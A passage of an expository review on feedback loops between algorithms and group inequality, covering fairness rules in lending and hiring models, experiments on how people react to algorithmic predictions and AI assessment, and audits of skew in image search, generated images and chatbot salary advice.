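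The case for fairness rules is stronger when the model underpredicts. If the bank underestimates how likely a group is to repay, it lends too little to the group with or without a rule, and Liu, Dean and colleagues showed that this widens the range of circumstances in which a rule helps. More recent theory suggests that the rule may also reduce the decision-maker's expected payoff only slightly in such cases. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) simulated hiring with signals biased against one group. When the bias was moderate, requiring equal selection rates lowered the employer's payoff only slightly, even as measured by the biased signals, although selection rates differed considerably without the rule.

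The lending model covers one round and assumes that a refusal has no effect on the person refused, so it leaves out discouragement. It counts the harm of too many loans in full, but the harm of too few only as missed gains. The researchers note that the model could include harm from refusal, which would make generous lending look better. They also propose that the bank aim directly to raise the disadvantaged group's average score, within a limit on lost profit, which requires a good forecast of how each decision affects people. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a way to train classifiers that meet a chosen standard for such later effects, using records of how people fared under an earlier model.

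### A hiring rule that applies only at entry

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, reached a more hopeful result about equal selection rates. Workers in their model start in a temporary job market, where employers must hire from each group in proportion to its size, and then move to a permanent one without that rule. The groups have the same distribution of ability, but their education costs depend on their reputation, meaning the share of a group's members who have recently done well at work. A group with a poor reputation has fewer resources, so reaching the same level of education costs its members more than equally able members of other groups.

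In this model, the disadvantaged group stays behind if employers ignore group membership. When employers apply one standard of education to everyone, members of that group need more ability than others to meet it. Fewer of them are hired, so the group's reputation stays low and its education costs stay high. Under the rule, equally able people from both groups are hired at the same rate. The successes of those hired from the disadvantaged group raise its reputation, which lowers the cost of education for its next generation. Hu and Chen proved that the two groups converge on a single stable reputation. By then, employers would hire equally from both groups even without the rule.

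This seems to contradict Coate and Loury, but a lower standard has different effects in the two models. Hu and Chen's employers can see how much education each applicant has, so nobody gets in without investing. A lower standard for the disadvantaged group requires less education, so more people find it worth meeting. In Coate and Loury's model, employers see only a noisy test result, and a lower standard lets in people who have not invested at all. Coate and Loury's quota also covers the final reward, while Hu and Chen's rule covers only entry. After that, workers in Hu and Chen's model keep a well-paid job by building up a record of good work, so even someone who gets in easily has a reason to make an effort.

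Hu and Chen also proved that, compared with hiring that ignores group membership or hiring by statistical discrimination, their rule makes the disadvantaged group better off and nobody worse off. This result depends on employers wanting more skilled workers than they can find. If good jobs are scarce, helping one group may leave the other worse off.

Their finding about hiring without regard to group has a parallel in university admissions. Krishnamurthy and Edlin, in *Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions*, showed that when stereotypes about disadvantaged students result from social inequality, they can persist even if a university applies the same standard to everyone. To eliminate them, the university would have to set a higher standard for disadvantaged students, and so admit fewer of them. A rule that improves employers' or lecturers' opinions of the disadvantaged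 students who are admitted can therefore widen the gap in admissions.

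## How people respond to being scored by an algorithm

In the models of Coate and Loury and their successors, people invest less only when the return on investing falls. Real people may also take a low prediction as a verdict on their ability, an insult or an excuse. A few experiments have tested how people respond when they learn an algorithm's prediction about them, or learn that an algorithm will judge them. Some people did worse or stayed away, but others tried harder or applied more often.

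### Living up or down to a prediction

Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, recruited 566 people online to play an investment game for real money between an investor and a borrower. The investor starts with 10 units and either keeps them or gives them all to the borrower, in which case they become 30. The borrower can then pay back any amount, including nothing. All 566 played as borrowers, and their investors had made their choices in an earlier pilot study.

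Before the game, the borrowers filled in a questionnaire. A machine-learning model used their answers on 12 personal traits to predict whether they would repay more than 10 units, the point at which the investor gains from having trusted them. Bauer and Gill then asked each borrower to name two repayments, one for a favourable prediction and one for an unfavourable prediction, and carried out whichever matched the model's real prediction. This let them observe how people react to predictions that the model never made about them. One drawback is that someone who writes down two amounts side by side may feel that the amounts ought to differ.

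One group of borrowers played without any prediction. For the other four groups, Bauer and Gill varied who made the prediction and whether the investor had seen it before deciding. The "experts" were researchers in psychology, economics and information systems, whose judgements Bauer and Gill had turned into a rule. The average repayments were as follows:

| Source of the prediction | Did the investor see it? | Repaid if favourable | Repaid if unfavourable |
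|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | – | 12.15 | 12.15 |
| Algorithm | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Algorithm | No | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 |
| Experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 |

When the investor had seen the algorithm's prediction, a favourable one raised repayment by 11 percent and an unfavourable one lowered it by 25 percent. One explanation Bauer and Gill suggest is anchoring, the tendency of people's judgement to shift towards a number or label they have just seen. Anchoring could explain why borrowers repaid 1.7 units less after an unfavourable prediction that the investor never saw, although the statistical evidence for that drop is fairly weak.

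The other 1.3 units came from knowing that the investor had seen the unfavourable prediction and invested anyway. Bauer and Gill attribute this to "moral wiggle room", an ambiguity that lets people act selfishly without feeling guilty. The borrower can tell herself that an investor who trusts a supposedly bad payer must not expect much back. Borrowers did not use this excuse when the investor had overridden human experts. They believed that investors had more faith in experts than in algorithms, so they seem to have regarded the investment as a real act of trust that deserved a reward. In fact, investors rated the two sources as about equally accurate.

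Borrowers' guesses about what investors expected fit this account. Without a prediction, they thought the investor expected 12.56 units. After an unfavourable prediction from the algorithm, this fell to 9.14 if the investor had not seen the prediction and to 5.79 if the investor had. But Bauer and Gill asked for these guesses after the borrowers had chosen their repayments, so some borrowers may have been justifying what they had done.

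Borrowers moved towards their predictions mainly when the predictions were wrong. Bauer and Gill used a survey question about returning favours to sort borrowers into more and less cooperative types. The sorting was rough, since the question correctly identified only 63 percent of borrowers in the group without predictions. Cooperative borrowers repaid an average of 13.73 units without a prediction and 9.49 after an unfavourable one that the investor had seen, which put them below the 10-unit line. Less cooperative borrowers went from 9.41 to 12.46 after a favourable prediction. Predictions that matched a person's type made no clear difference. As people moved towards their predictions, the model also appeared more accurate, with accuracy 19.4 percent higher when borrowers and investors knew the prediction than when nobody did.

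These results show that a false prediction about a person can help bring about the behaviour it predicts, but they are weaker evidence for a feedback loop that works through discouragement. The experiment used predictions about individuals and did not involve demographic groups. A borrower who repays less also keeps more money, whereas someone who gives up on training or applying is usually worse off. The largest drop occurred among people whom the investor had chosen despite a low score, so the nearest equivalent in hiring is a recruit who learns that the software advised against her and then works less hard.

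Borrowers who are funded despite an unfavourable prediction may be too rare to change the repayment records much, and they become rarer the more closely decision-makers follow the score. In Bauer and Gill's small pilot study, investors overrode an unfavourable prediction about 15 percent of the time. Suppose a model wrongly gives an unfavourable prediction to 40 percent of the cooperative people in one group and 20 percent in another, and investors fund everyone with a favourable one. People with an unfavourable prediction then make up about 9 percent of the funded borrowers in the first group and 4 percent in the second. If each repays 4.2 units less, the groups' average repayments differ by about a quarter of a unit, or less than 2 percent.

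### Trying harder against a biased algorithm

In an experiment, Yang (2026) told 553 participants that a hiring algorithm was biased against one of two groups, and assigned them to the groups at random. Participants could invest in becoming top performers, which improved their chance of getting the job. The disadvantaged group invested 17.7 percent more than the other, the opposite of what we would expect if bias in itself discouraged people.

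The result depends on how Yang designed the bias. Becoming a top performer raised a person's chance of being hired by 70 percentage points in both groups. With invented numbers, the chance might rise from 20 to 90 percent in the favoured group and from 10 to 80 percent in the other. The bias lowers the disadvantaged group's chances but doesn't change the return on effort. Coate and Loury's model would therefore predict equal investment by both groups. Yang's experiment tests only how people react to the bias itself, not what happens when the return falls for one group.

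The extra effort is more surprising if people dislike risk. In the invented example, a top performer from the disadvantaged group has a 20 percent chance of paying for the investment and still not getting the job, compared with 10 percent for someone in the favoured group, so cautious people should invest less when the algorithm is biased against them. Risk seems to have held some participants back, since the disadvantaged group invested 24 percent more when Yang removed the financial risk. Role models, another common remedy for discouragement, had little effect.

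If people generally reacted like this, the feedback gain could be negative. If outside causes added 2 points a round and the gain were −0.2, for example, the gap would settle at 1.7 points, slightly less than the 2 points it would be without a loop. The disadvantaged group would still be worse off, because its members would be working harder for a job they are less likely to get. Performance records alone would not show this, and the group might even seem to have an advantage.

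Random assignment made Yang's groups comparable, but it also meant participants had no history with their group. They had not watched relatives fail to get such jobs or spent years hearing that people like them were unsuited to the work. They also knew for certain, as real applicants rarely can, that the algorithm was biased and that effort would still be rewarded.

### Biased managers and teachers

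The closest evidence on groups that do have such a history concerns human evaluators. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied 204 new cashiers in 34 shops of a French grocery chain. Going by their names, 28 percent were of North African or sub-Saharan African origin. A computer program set the cashiers' shifts without asking for their preferences, so each worked under different managers for reasons unrelated to how well she worked.

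Glover and colleagues measured the managers' bias with an implicit association test, which compares how quickly someone pairs North African and French names with words like "incompetent". They compared each cashier's work under more and less biased managers. The majority cashiers served as a check, because a manager who is simply bad at the job should make everyone's work worse.

Only minority cashiers did worse under biased managers. For each standard deviation of bias, they were absent about 1 percentage point more often, a large effect given that new cashiers missed only 1.6 percent of their shifts on average. When they came to work, they scanned 0.28 fewer items per minute, compared with an average of 18.5, and took 1.2 seconds longer between customers. They also left the shop almost four minutes earlier, mostly because they were less likely to stay after their shift ended. The average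 manager was 1.35 standard deviations away from neutral, so typical effects were about a third larger. The true effects may be larger still, because the test is a noisy measure of bias.

These differences are easy to miss in the company's records because, averaged over all managers, minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well. Under unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9 percent more customers than majority cashiers. Glover and colleagues suggest that the company had set a higher hiring standard for minority applicants because biased managers had lowered the performance of those it hired. This would be a complete feedback loop with managers in place of an algorithm, though the researchers inferred the hiring standard from the cashiers' performance rather than observing it.

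A hiring model trained on the same records would have a similar problem. In those records, minority cashiers serve about 2 percent more customers than others, when they could serve 9 percent more. A model that used qualifications and origin to predict performance would predict lower performance for a minority applicant than for an equally qualified majority applicant. To avoid this, the company would need to record which manager was on duty and know how biased that manager was.

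It is less clear that the cashiers were discouraged. Glover and colleagues later surveyed former cashiers, about half of whom responded. Minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them less confidence. They were less likely to remember those managers, which suggests that biased managers had spent less time with them. Cashiers overall worked better under managers they later remembered. Biased managers also gave minority cashiers fewer cleaning jobs. The managers seem to have withdrawn first, perhaps because they felt awkward or worried about appearing prejudiced, and the cashiers then made less effort.

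This mechanism doesn't carry over directly to software, because a model that scores cashiers has no in-person contact with them. The model could still have the same effect if a manager reads the scores and spends less time with the cashiers who have low ones. In that case, hiding the scores from the manager might help, but hiding them from the cashiers would not.

Carlana (2019) tested how strongly Italian maths teachers associated science with men, and then followed their pupils. Girls taught by teachers with stronger stereotypes fell further behind boys in maths and more often chose a less demanding type of secondary school. They also had less confidence in their maths ability, and this discouragement appears to explain at least part of the effect. The teachers recommended a type of school to each pupil, and girls tended to follow the recommendation. Such a recommendation resembles a score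 because it predicts how well the pupil will do and the pupil may act on it. But these teachers had also taught the pupils for years, so the harm may have come from the teaching as much as from the prediction.

### Who applies when AI does the assessing

The people in the studies so far had already entered the shop, the classroom or the experiment, but a job applicant can walk away before anyone judges her. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) tested whether AI evaluation makes this more likely. Avery and colleagues advertised a real web developer job in the United States, and 726 people expressed interest, about three quarters of them men. They invited all of them to answer five interview questions in writing. They told some, chosen at random, that AI software would evaluate the answers, and told the others that the hiring team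 would. The interviews were otherwise the same.

Women became more likely to finish their applications when they expected AI to assess them, and men became less likely to:

| | Hiring team assesses | AI assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Women who finished | 52% | 69% |
| Men who finished | 60% | 48% |

As a result, women made up 29 percent of finished applications with AI and 22 percent with the hiring team. The shift in who finished is statistically well supported, but the difference in women's share could be due to chance.

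Avery and colleagues then surveyed 129 people who worked in tech. Women were about twice as likely as men to expect more bias against themselves from human evaluators than from AI. Women may therefore prefer an algorithm, even if they don't fully trust it, because they trust a hiring team even less. Men expected about as much bias from AI as from human evaluators, so expected bias doesn't explain why fewer of them finished. Both men and women expected more competitors when a company uses AI, which may have put some people off.

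None of these applicants had received a low score. They were reacting to what they believed about the evaluator, so a model that underpredicts women could attract them just as well until they saw its decisions. The experiment ran from November 2021 to February 2022, before most people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, so attitudes to AI may have changed since.

In a larger experiment that began in April 2024, described in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,296 applicants for three types of tech job to different next steps. Some only had to click a link to confirm that they were still interested, and 85 percent did. Of those invited to a live online interview, 68 percent took part. Most applicants were instead invited to record audio or video answers to set questions with no interviewer present, and 40 percent of them finished.

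Women and men were equally likely to confirm their interest by clicking a link, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. Among applicants with a college degree, 87 percent clicked the link and 41 percent finished a recording, almost the same as among applicants in general, so the recordings did not simply screen out weak applicants. In a separate experiment with hypothetical jobs, people expected more competition and thought the process was less fair when a company used recorded interviews.

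For recorded interviews, telling applicants that AI rather than the hiring team would assess them lowered completion by 3 points, which could easily be chance. The experiment does show that the format of an interview can put off far more people than the use of AI to assess it. Its result for AI assessment does not contradict the earlier experiment, where the overall difference was also too small to distinguish from chance because women and men responded in opposite ways.

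In the same experiment, the AI tool also gave women and under-represented racial minorities higher scores than professional recruiters did. Shortlists based on its scores would contain over 10 percentage points more women. The tool's scores were also at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who would have a new job or a senior position a year later, so the higher scores do not seem to have been simply inflated. A company that adopts recorded interviews together with such a tool may therefore lose women at the start of the process but gain them at the shortlist. A representation gap among its applicants would be poor evidence of whether the model underpredicts women.

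How a company describes its algorithm may also affect how people respond to it. Researchers including Yakov Bart, a marketing professor at Northeastern University, found that people see hiring algorithms as fairest, and are more motivated to apply, when companies say the software ignores gender, race and age. Avery and colleagues describe an online experiment by Dargnies and colleagues in which people preferred to leave a hiring decision to a human, but more of them chose the algorithm when they knew it would not consider gender.

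Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026) obtained a related result without an algorithm. In their simulated online job market, candidates applied for a coding task and other participants acted as recruiters. Candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job applied more often when their CVs hid their gender and age. Boring and colleagues also suggest that perceived bias in a rejection may discourage people from applying again. It could also have the opposite effect, because a woman who blames a rejection on prejudice has less reason to doubt her skills than one rejected by a blind process.

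Promising to ignore gender seems to attract applicants, but *Bias in Bios* showed that ignoring gender does not ensure that a model treats them equally. An employer could truthfully announce that its software ignores gender, receive more applications from women and continue to underpredict their success.

### Showing students their odds

Predictions can also reach people before any decision, as advice about where they stand a chance. Many American high schools use Naviance, software that shows students the grades, test scores and admission results of earlier applicants from their own school, so they can estimate their own odds. *Changing College Choices with Personalized Admissions Information at Scale* (Mulhern, 2021) reports that more than 40 percent of high school students have access to such information. It finds that the information leads students to apply to and enrol at colleges whose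 past results they can see, especially when those results suggest they are likely to get in.

Seeing how their scores compare with those of admitted students can make strong students too cautious about where they apply. KQED's *Two studies find admissions scattergrams reduce applications to elite colleges* describes research led by Sabina Tomkins of the University of Michigan. Before schools introduced Naviance, one college received the third-most applications from high-achieving students. Afterwards it dropped out of their top ten, and these students became much more likely to apply to local colleges. Tomkins doesn't know exactly why. Students may feel intimidated when their scores are slightly below the average of those admitted, or they may want to avoid the risk of rejection. The average is misleading because many admitted students score below it.

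The software also creates a small feedback loop. To protect students' privacy, Naviance shows results for a college only if enough earlier students from the same school applied there. If too few did, later students see no results for it and, Mulhern's findings suggest, tend to apply elsewhere. The college's results may then stay hidden even if the school's students would have a good chance of getting in. This loop comes from missing information rather than from a prediction that students will fail.

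Telling students their odds can make them underestimate their chances, but it can also correct an underestimate and lead more of them to succeed. Chile has a central system that assigns applicants to university programmes, and many applicants leave out programmes they would like and could get into, or fail to include a safe option. *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale* reports a large field experiment with the country's Ministry of Education, in which personalised admission odds made students who had previously been left without a place 44 percent more likely to get one.

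These studies do not test a forecast that is wrong for one group in particular. If software underpredicted the chances of students from poor families, for example, the American evidence suggests that some of them would apply elsewhere. Believing the forecast and having other places to apply would be enough, even if they did not feel hurt or lose confidence in their ability. A student with only one affordable college nearby might apply there anyway.

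### When people give up and when they try harder

The clearest reason to expect people to try harder is that they can see effort improve their chances. Yang's participants knew that becoming a top performer would raise their chances as much as anyone's. If effort starts to help one group less, theory predicts that its members will try less hard, but none of these experiments created that situation and measured the response. The support for extra effort comes from a single experiment with artificial groups, and the support for reduced effort is still mostly theoretical.

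There is stronger evidence that people leave when leaving is easy. In a randomised experiment with real jobs, more than half of the applicants who would have clicked a link did not complete a recorded interview. Students in the studies of Naviance also changed their plans with little difficulty. In the interview experiment, though, the format drove people away, not a low prediction. Nobody has run an equally large experiment in which software gives real applicants from one group unfairly low scores and researchers then count how many apply again.

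A woman who expects bias may both apply for fewer jobs and prepare harder for each one. The next model would be trained on fewer records of women, but with a higher success rate among them, which could reduce how much it underpredicts women's success. Women would still be under-represented among applicants, so the gender gap in the occupation could persist.

People's response to an algorithm also depends on how they see the alternative. The women in the web developer experiment had good reason to compare AI with human recruiters, since professional evaluators later scored women lower than men when they could see applicants' names, but equally when they could not. The evidence that women prefer AI for this reason is moderate at best, because it rests on fewer than 200 women applicants and a small survey. If the pattern holds more widely, the same algorithm could deter applicants from an employer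 they had trusted to treat them fairly and attract them to one they had not trusted.

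## How search results, generated images and chatbot advice affect ambitions

An algorithm can also influence people it never scores. A girl who searches for pictures of engineers may see mostly men, and a woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request may get a lower figure than a man with the same CV. For this to contribute to a feedback loop, the system's output has to be skewed, seeing it has to change what people believe, and those beliefs have to change what they do. Researchers have often measured skewed output, and several experiments have measured changes in belief. Researchers have rarely measured what people did afterwards, especially people from the group underrepresented in the pictures.

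### Pictures of people at work

*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared the first 100 Google Images results for each of 45 occupations, collected in July 2013, with American employment statistics. For an occupation in which women held half of the jobs, about 45 percent of the pictures would show women. The results also seemed to exaggerate stereotypes slightly, making male-dominated occupations look even more male, though the statistical evidence for this was borderline.

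Metaxa and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, repeated the comparison with employment figures for 2020. Women made up 42 percent of the people pictured in an evenly split occupation, down from 45 percent in the first audit. This drop doesn't show that search results got worse, because the first audit's margin of error ran from 39 to 48 percent. They conclude only that there was little improvement. People of colour made up 16 percent of those pictured in an occupation where they held 22 percent of the jobs.

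A 2018 audit, Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches*, also found that men were overrepresented in the results for most of the jobs it examined, and that women appeared further down the page for many. But it casts doubt on whether search engines exaggerate stereotypes. According to the trade publication HR Dive, one gender held at least 80 percent of the positions in 38 percent of the jobs studied but dominated only 21 percent of the image searches. Image results may even overstate the share of women in occupations that have very few.

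*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison, covering 685 occupations. It used Google results from August 2020 and scored each occupation from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). Converted to percentages, the scores put women's average share at 46 percent in the census and 42.5 percent in the pictures. Across these audits, women's share of the pictures is typically 3 to 8 points too low.

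Part of the reason may be that people like pictures that fit a stereotype. When Kay and colleagues asked participants to choose a picture for a business presentation, participants more often chose someone of the occupation's majority gender, even after the researchers controlled for how competent or professional the person looked. Participants also rated a page of results more highly when it matched the stereotype, so a company that wants satisfied users has little reason to correct the skew. Counting the women in the results doesn't capture all the harm, because many of the women "construction workers" were sexualised caricatures, and each one would raise women's measured share.

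All of these audits used occupations chosen by researchers. *Perceptions in Pixels* notes that research on image search has mostly used such hand-picked queries. These may differ from what people search for, and the image results for "engineer" don't affect someone who never searches for that word.

Pictures can also give a false impression of working women's ages. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), who also ran the ChatGPT resume test, analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos for *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*. They found that women were consistently shown as younger than men. On the film website IMDb, for example, female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones. But American census data show no systematic age difference between women and men at work. Nine language models trained on web text also associated women with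 youth.

The age difference in Google's pictures was larger in occupations with higher status and pay, which could leave young women with few examples of women in charge. But the pattern is weak. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.11, so status or pay explains only about 1 percent of the variation between occupations.

Image generators can produce a much larger skew. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for photos of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85 percent of the results, although men of all races hold 44.3 percent of these jobs in the United States. The test covered one occupation and an older model, so it doesn't show how skewed generated images are in general.

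### Lower salary targets for women

Chatbots can also recommend what a person should aim for. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) analysed 86,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer. In the first 6,000, the candidates stated their gender and had identical qualifications. They were 35 or 45 years old and applying for one of three jobs, such as marketing manager. On average, the recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men.

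The other 80,000 requests went to four language models and indicated gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest gap, at $1,594, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at $15,915. The average gap was $5,820, though Born and colleagues warn that this figure depends heavily on how much weight each model gets.

They also report the differences as Cohen's *d*, which divides a difference by the spread of the answers. The values ranged from 0.14 to 0.56. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen recommendation for a man would be higher than one for a woman about 54 percent of the time at 0.14 and 65 percent at 0.56, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias.

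The models also suggested that women and men negotiate for different things. In the first experiment, 80 percent of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89 percent of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. In the second, the models ranked 25 possible terms by priority. The odds of a higher ranking for remote or hybrid work were 2.3 times as great for women, and the ranking of parental leave differed almost as much. Company shares and help with relocation ranked higher for men. These differences closely followed the stereotype of men as breadwinners and women as caregivers. When 500 American adults rated how strongly each term suggested a breadwinner or a caregiver, their ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with the gender differences in the models' rankings.

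If women in these jobs earn less, the lower salary figures suggested to them might accurately forecast what an employer will pay, just as Austria's scores for job seekers may have been accurate. Women may also, on average, care more about flexible hours. Born and colleagues respond that none of the candidates had mentioned children or preferences, so the models' advice was based on their gender, which is statistical discrimination even if the averages are right. They also cite research suggesting that women's and men's stated preferences for family-friendly terms become more alike when people are reminded of the long-term cost in pay.

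Following the advice could have large effects. Someone whose starting salary is $5,000 lower and who gets a 3 percent raise every year earns about $57,000 less over ten years. Women's share of the occupation may stay the same despite a pay gap, but lower pay reduces the return on training for the occupation, which in Coate and Loury's model leads fewer people to train. Advice to seek shorter hours instead of client work could also reduce women's share of senior positions, because client work often leads to promotion.

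A user is unlikely to notice such bias. An employer can compare the offers it makes to women and men, but a candidate sees only the advice she receives, and each recommendation looks reasonable by itself. Yang observed that people who knew an algorithm was biased against them made extra effort, but users who don't notice the bias are unlikely to respond this way.

No users took part in the study, so it measures only the skew in the advice. Born and colleagues note that decades of research link people's expectations before a negotiation to how they bargain, which makes it plausible that skewed advice affects how users bargain. Researchers would have to give real job seekers different advice at random and record what they ask for and what they get to measure this effect.

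### How much pictures change beliefs

Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the share of women in various occupations. Two weeks later, they showed the same people image search results with a manipulated share of women and asked for new estimates. The first estimates were already quite accurate, and raising women's share of the pictures by 10 percentage points raised the new estimates by only 0.7 points. At that rate, the 5-point underrepresentation of women in Google's results would lower people's estimates by about a third of a point. The experiment didn't measure how long the effect lasts, because people gave their new estimates immediately after seeing the pictures.

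In a 2024 study comparing pictures with text, Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 Americans look up either 22 occupations on Google Images or Google News, or unrelated things such as apples. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men. On a scale from 0 to 1, the associations were 0.06 stronger among people who had searched for pictures than in either of the other groups. News articles had no measurable effect, perhaps because text often leaves a person's gender unstated. The pictures people found were 0.42 more gendered than the articles, so about a seventh of that difference carried over into their beliefs.

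The researchers also gave participants an implicit association test, similar to the one the French managers took, of how readily they linked men with science and women with the liberal arts. Three days later, the people who had searched for pictures still showed a stronger link than those who had looked up unrelated things. This is the longest follow-up in any of these experiments with pictures, but the researchers call these results only suggestive, partly because psychologists disagree about how reliable the test is.

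The 2025 experiment on age used a similar design with 459 people. Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated the average age in the occupation to be 5.5 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man. Much of this difference may have existed beforehand, since people chose their own pictures. Participants who had not searched for occupations also thought that workers were 2.15 years younger in occupations they associated with women. According to Guilbeault and colleagues, searching for pictures widened this difference by 0.84 years. Participants who had not seen the pictures also recommended hiring younger workers in occupations associated with women, which shows a link between two beliefs rather than an effect of searching.

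With generated pictures, the effect was larger. Glickman and Sharot showed 100 people six faces at a time and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. The participants then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. Their choices changed as follows:

| Person chosen | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% |
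| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% |

Overall, the share of choices going to women fell from 46.3 to 41.6 percent. A second group saw abstract patterns instead of managers, and its choices did not change significantly. Participants chose white men 5.8 percentage points more often after seeing pictures in which white men made up 85 percent of managers. Their choices thus moved about 11 percent of the way toward the proportion in the pictures, similar to the shifts in the two experiments with Google Images. The effect on beliefs may therefore have been larger mostly because the pictures were more skewed.

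Judging by these fractions, a single session probably does little to sustain a loop. If a seventh of the gap in the pictures carries over into beliefs, and every other step in the loop leaves the gap unchanged, the feedback gain is 0.14. An outside cause that would create a gap of 2 points on its own would then produce one of 2.3 points. But people see such pictures throughout their lives. If each page of results moved their beliefs 7 percent of the remaining distance towards what the pictures show, and they neither forgot nor learned anything else, ten pages would take them about halfway.

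Glickman and Sharot found some evidence that repetition matters. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, and saw the answers of an algorithm that overstated it by 25 percentage points on average. Their own estimates rose by about 2 points. When 50 other people worked with only this algorithm for five rounds, their error grew by about 1 point per round. People also underestimated how much the biased algorithm influenced them. An accurate algorithm made their estimates more accurate, so repeated exposure can also correct beliefs. Judging dots is very different from planning a career, though, and people have many other sources of information about who does which job.

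Pictures can change beliefs only as far as they differ from what people already think. Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) compared Google's pictures with public opinion across almost 3,000 occupations and social roles, and found that the pictures were more male by only 0.025 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 1 percentage point. The pictures therefore mostly confirm existing beliefs. They may help preserve a stereotype that would otherwise fade, but an experiment that measures changes in belief after one session would not detect this effect.

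### Occupations people know little about

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, tested how image search results affect people who have almost no other information. They first searched Google Images for the word "person" in the main language of 52 countries. In countries with greater gender inequality, more of the people pictured were men. They then used these proportions in an experiment that showed 130 Americans pictures of people in four occupations few of them would know, such as peruker (a wigmaker). The pictures showed nine men for every woman in some occupations, as in the most unequal countries, and equal numbers of men and women in others.

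Before seeing any pictures from search results, participants tended to think that a man was more likely than a woman to be a peruker. After they saw pictures with equal numbers of men and women, this tendency disappeared, and 58 percent of answers named a woman. After pictures of mostly men, 31 percent did, which was not a clear change from before. When choosing between a woman and a man applying for the job, participants picked the woman more often if they had seen equal numbers. In a follow-up with 137 people, answers shifted towards men after pictures of mostly men and towards women after pictures of mostly women.

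The effect is much larger than in the experiments with familiar occupations. A difference of 40 points in women's share of the pictures produced a difference of 27 points in the answers, although choosing the likelier gender is not the same as estimating a percentage. Some participants may have just repeated the pattern they saw in the pictures, since they had no other information and answered immediately. But a 14-year-old choosing school subjects may also know very little about what a surveyor or an actuary does. If pictures have more influence on people who know less about an occupation, experiments with adults and well-known occupations could underestimate the effect of pictures on early choices.

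Women's and men's beliefs about the occupations changed by similar amounts. That makes it more plausible that skewed search results also affect how women see their own prospects, but Vlasceanu and Amodio asked participants whom they would choose for the job, not whether they would want it themselves.

### From beliefs to ambitions

A belief about who usually does a job can affect a person's plans. A woman may take a shortage of women as a sign that she will not succeed or fit in, but she may also see it as a chance to stand out, or not care. Most of the experiments with pictures measured observers' views, so they cannot distinguish between these responses. An observer's belief may still matter if the observer is a recruiter, a parent or a teacher, but then other people's decisions hold the group back, rather than its own discouragement.

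Metaxa and colleagues asked people how much they would feel they belonged in an occupation after seeing different image search results. Their answers depended on the shares of women and people of colour in the pictures, and on their own gender and race. The experiment therefore measured a response from the affected groups themselves. A sense of belonging may influence whether someone applies for a job, but the experiment did not measure applications.

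Two studies tested how photographs seen outside search engines affect science and engineering students. Women who saw photographs of only male students reported a greater threat to their sense of belonging and self-esteem than men did, but this difference disappeared when the photographs included women. The photographs had no direct effect on the students' career intentions. Pictures could have a greater effect on younger students, who may be easier to put off because they have not yet chosen a degree.

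None of the experiments with search results or generated pictures followed people until they chose a degree or applied for a job, and three days is very short compared with the years over which people form career plans. Solène Delecourt, who worked on the 2025 study of age and gender, told Walsh that the distortions "could be widening gaps in the labor market". The study didn't measure this. Its findings on beliefs suggest that such an effect is possible, but the effect could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

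The effect would also be difficult to measure by comparing countries. Vlasceanu and Amodio found that image search results show more men in countries with greater inequality, but inequality may produce the pictures without being affected by them. A better test would randomly vary what young people see over several months and then compare the courses they choose. It would need many participants, because the pictures are only one of many influences on that choice.

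### Jobs people never see advertised

Skewed job advertising can reduce applications without changing anyone's beliefs, because even a confident woman cannot apply for a vacancy she never sees. Vlasceanu and Amodio cite research which found that Facebook's advertising algorithm disproportionately showed women ads for jobs such as nurse or secretary, and men ads for jobs such as janitor or taxi driver.

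An algorithm can show women fewer career advertisements without predicting anything about their ability or interest. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied an advertisement for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach women and men equally, but fewer women saw it. They attributed this to advertisers competing harder for young women's attention, which makes it more expensive, so an algorithm that tries to get the most views for the money shows the advertisement to more men.

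When an algorithm chooses who sees a job vacancy, more of the skew can carry over into behaviour than in the experiments with pictures. Suppose that an algorithm shows a vacancy to 6,000 men and 4,000 women, and that 1 percent of each group applies. The employer gets 60 applications from men and 40 from women, the same split as among the people who saw the vacancy. Other ways of finding the job would reduce the skew. If another 50 men and 50 women hear about it from friends and apply, women's share of the applicants rises from 40 to 45 percent.

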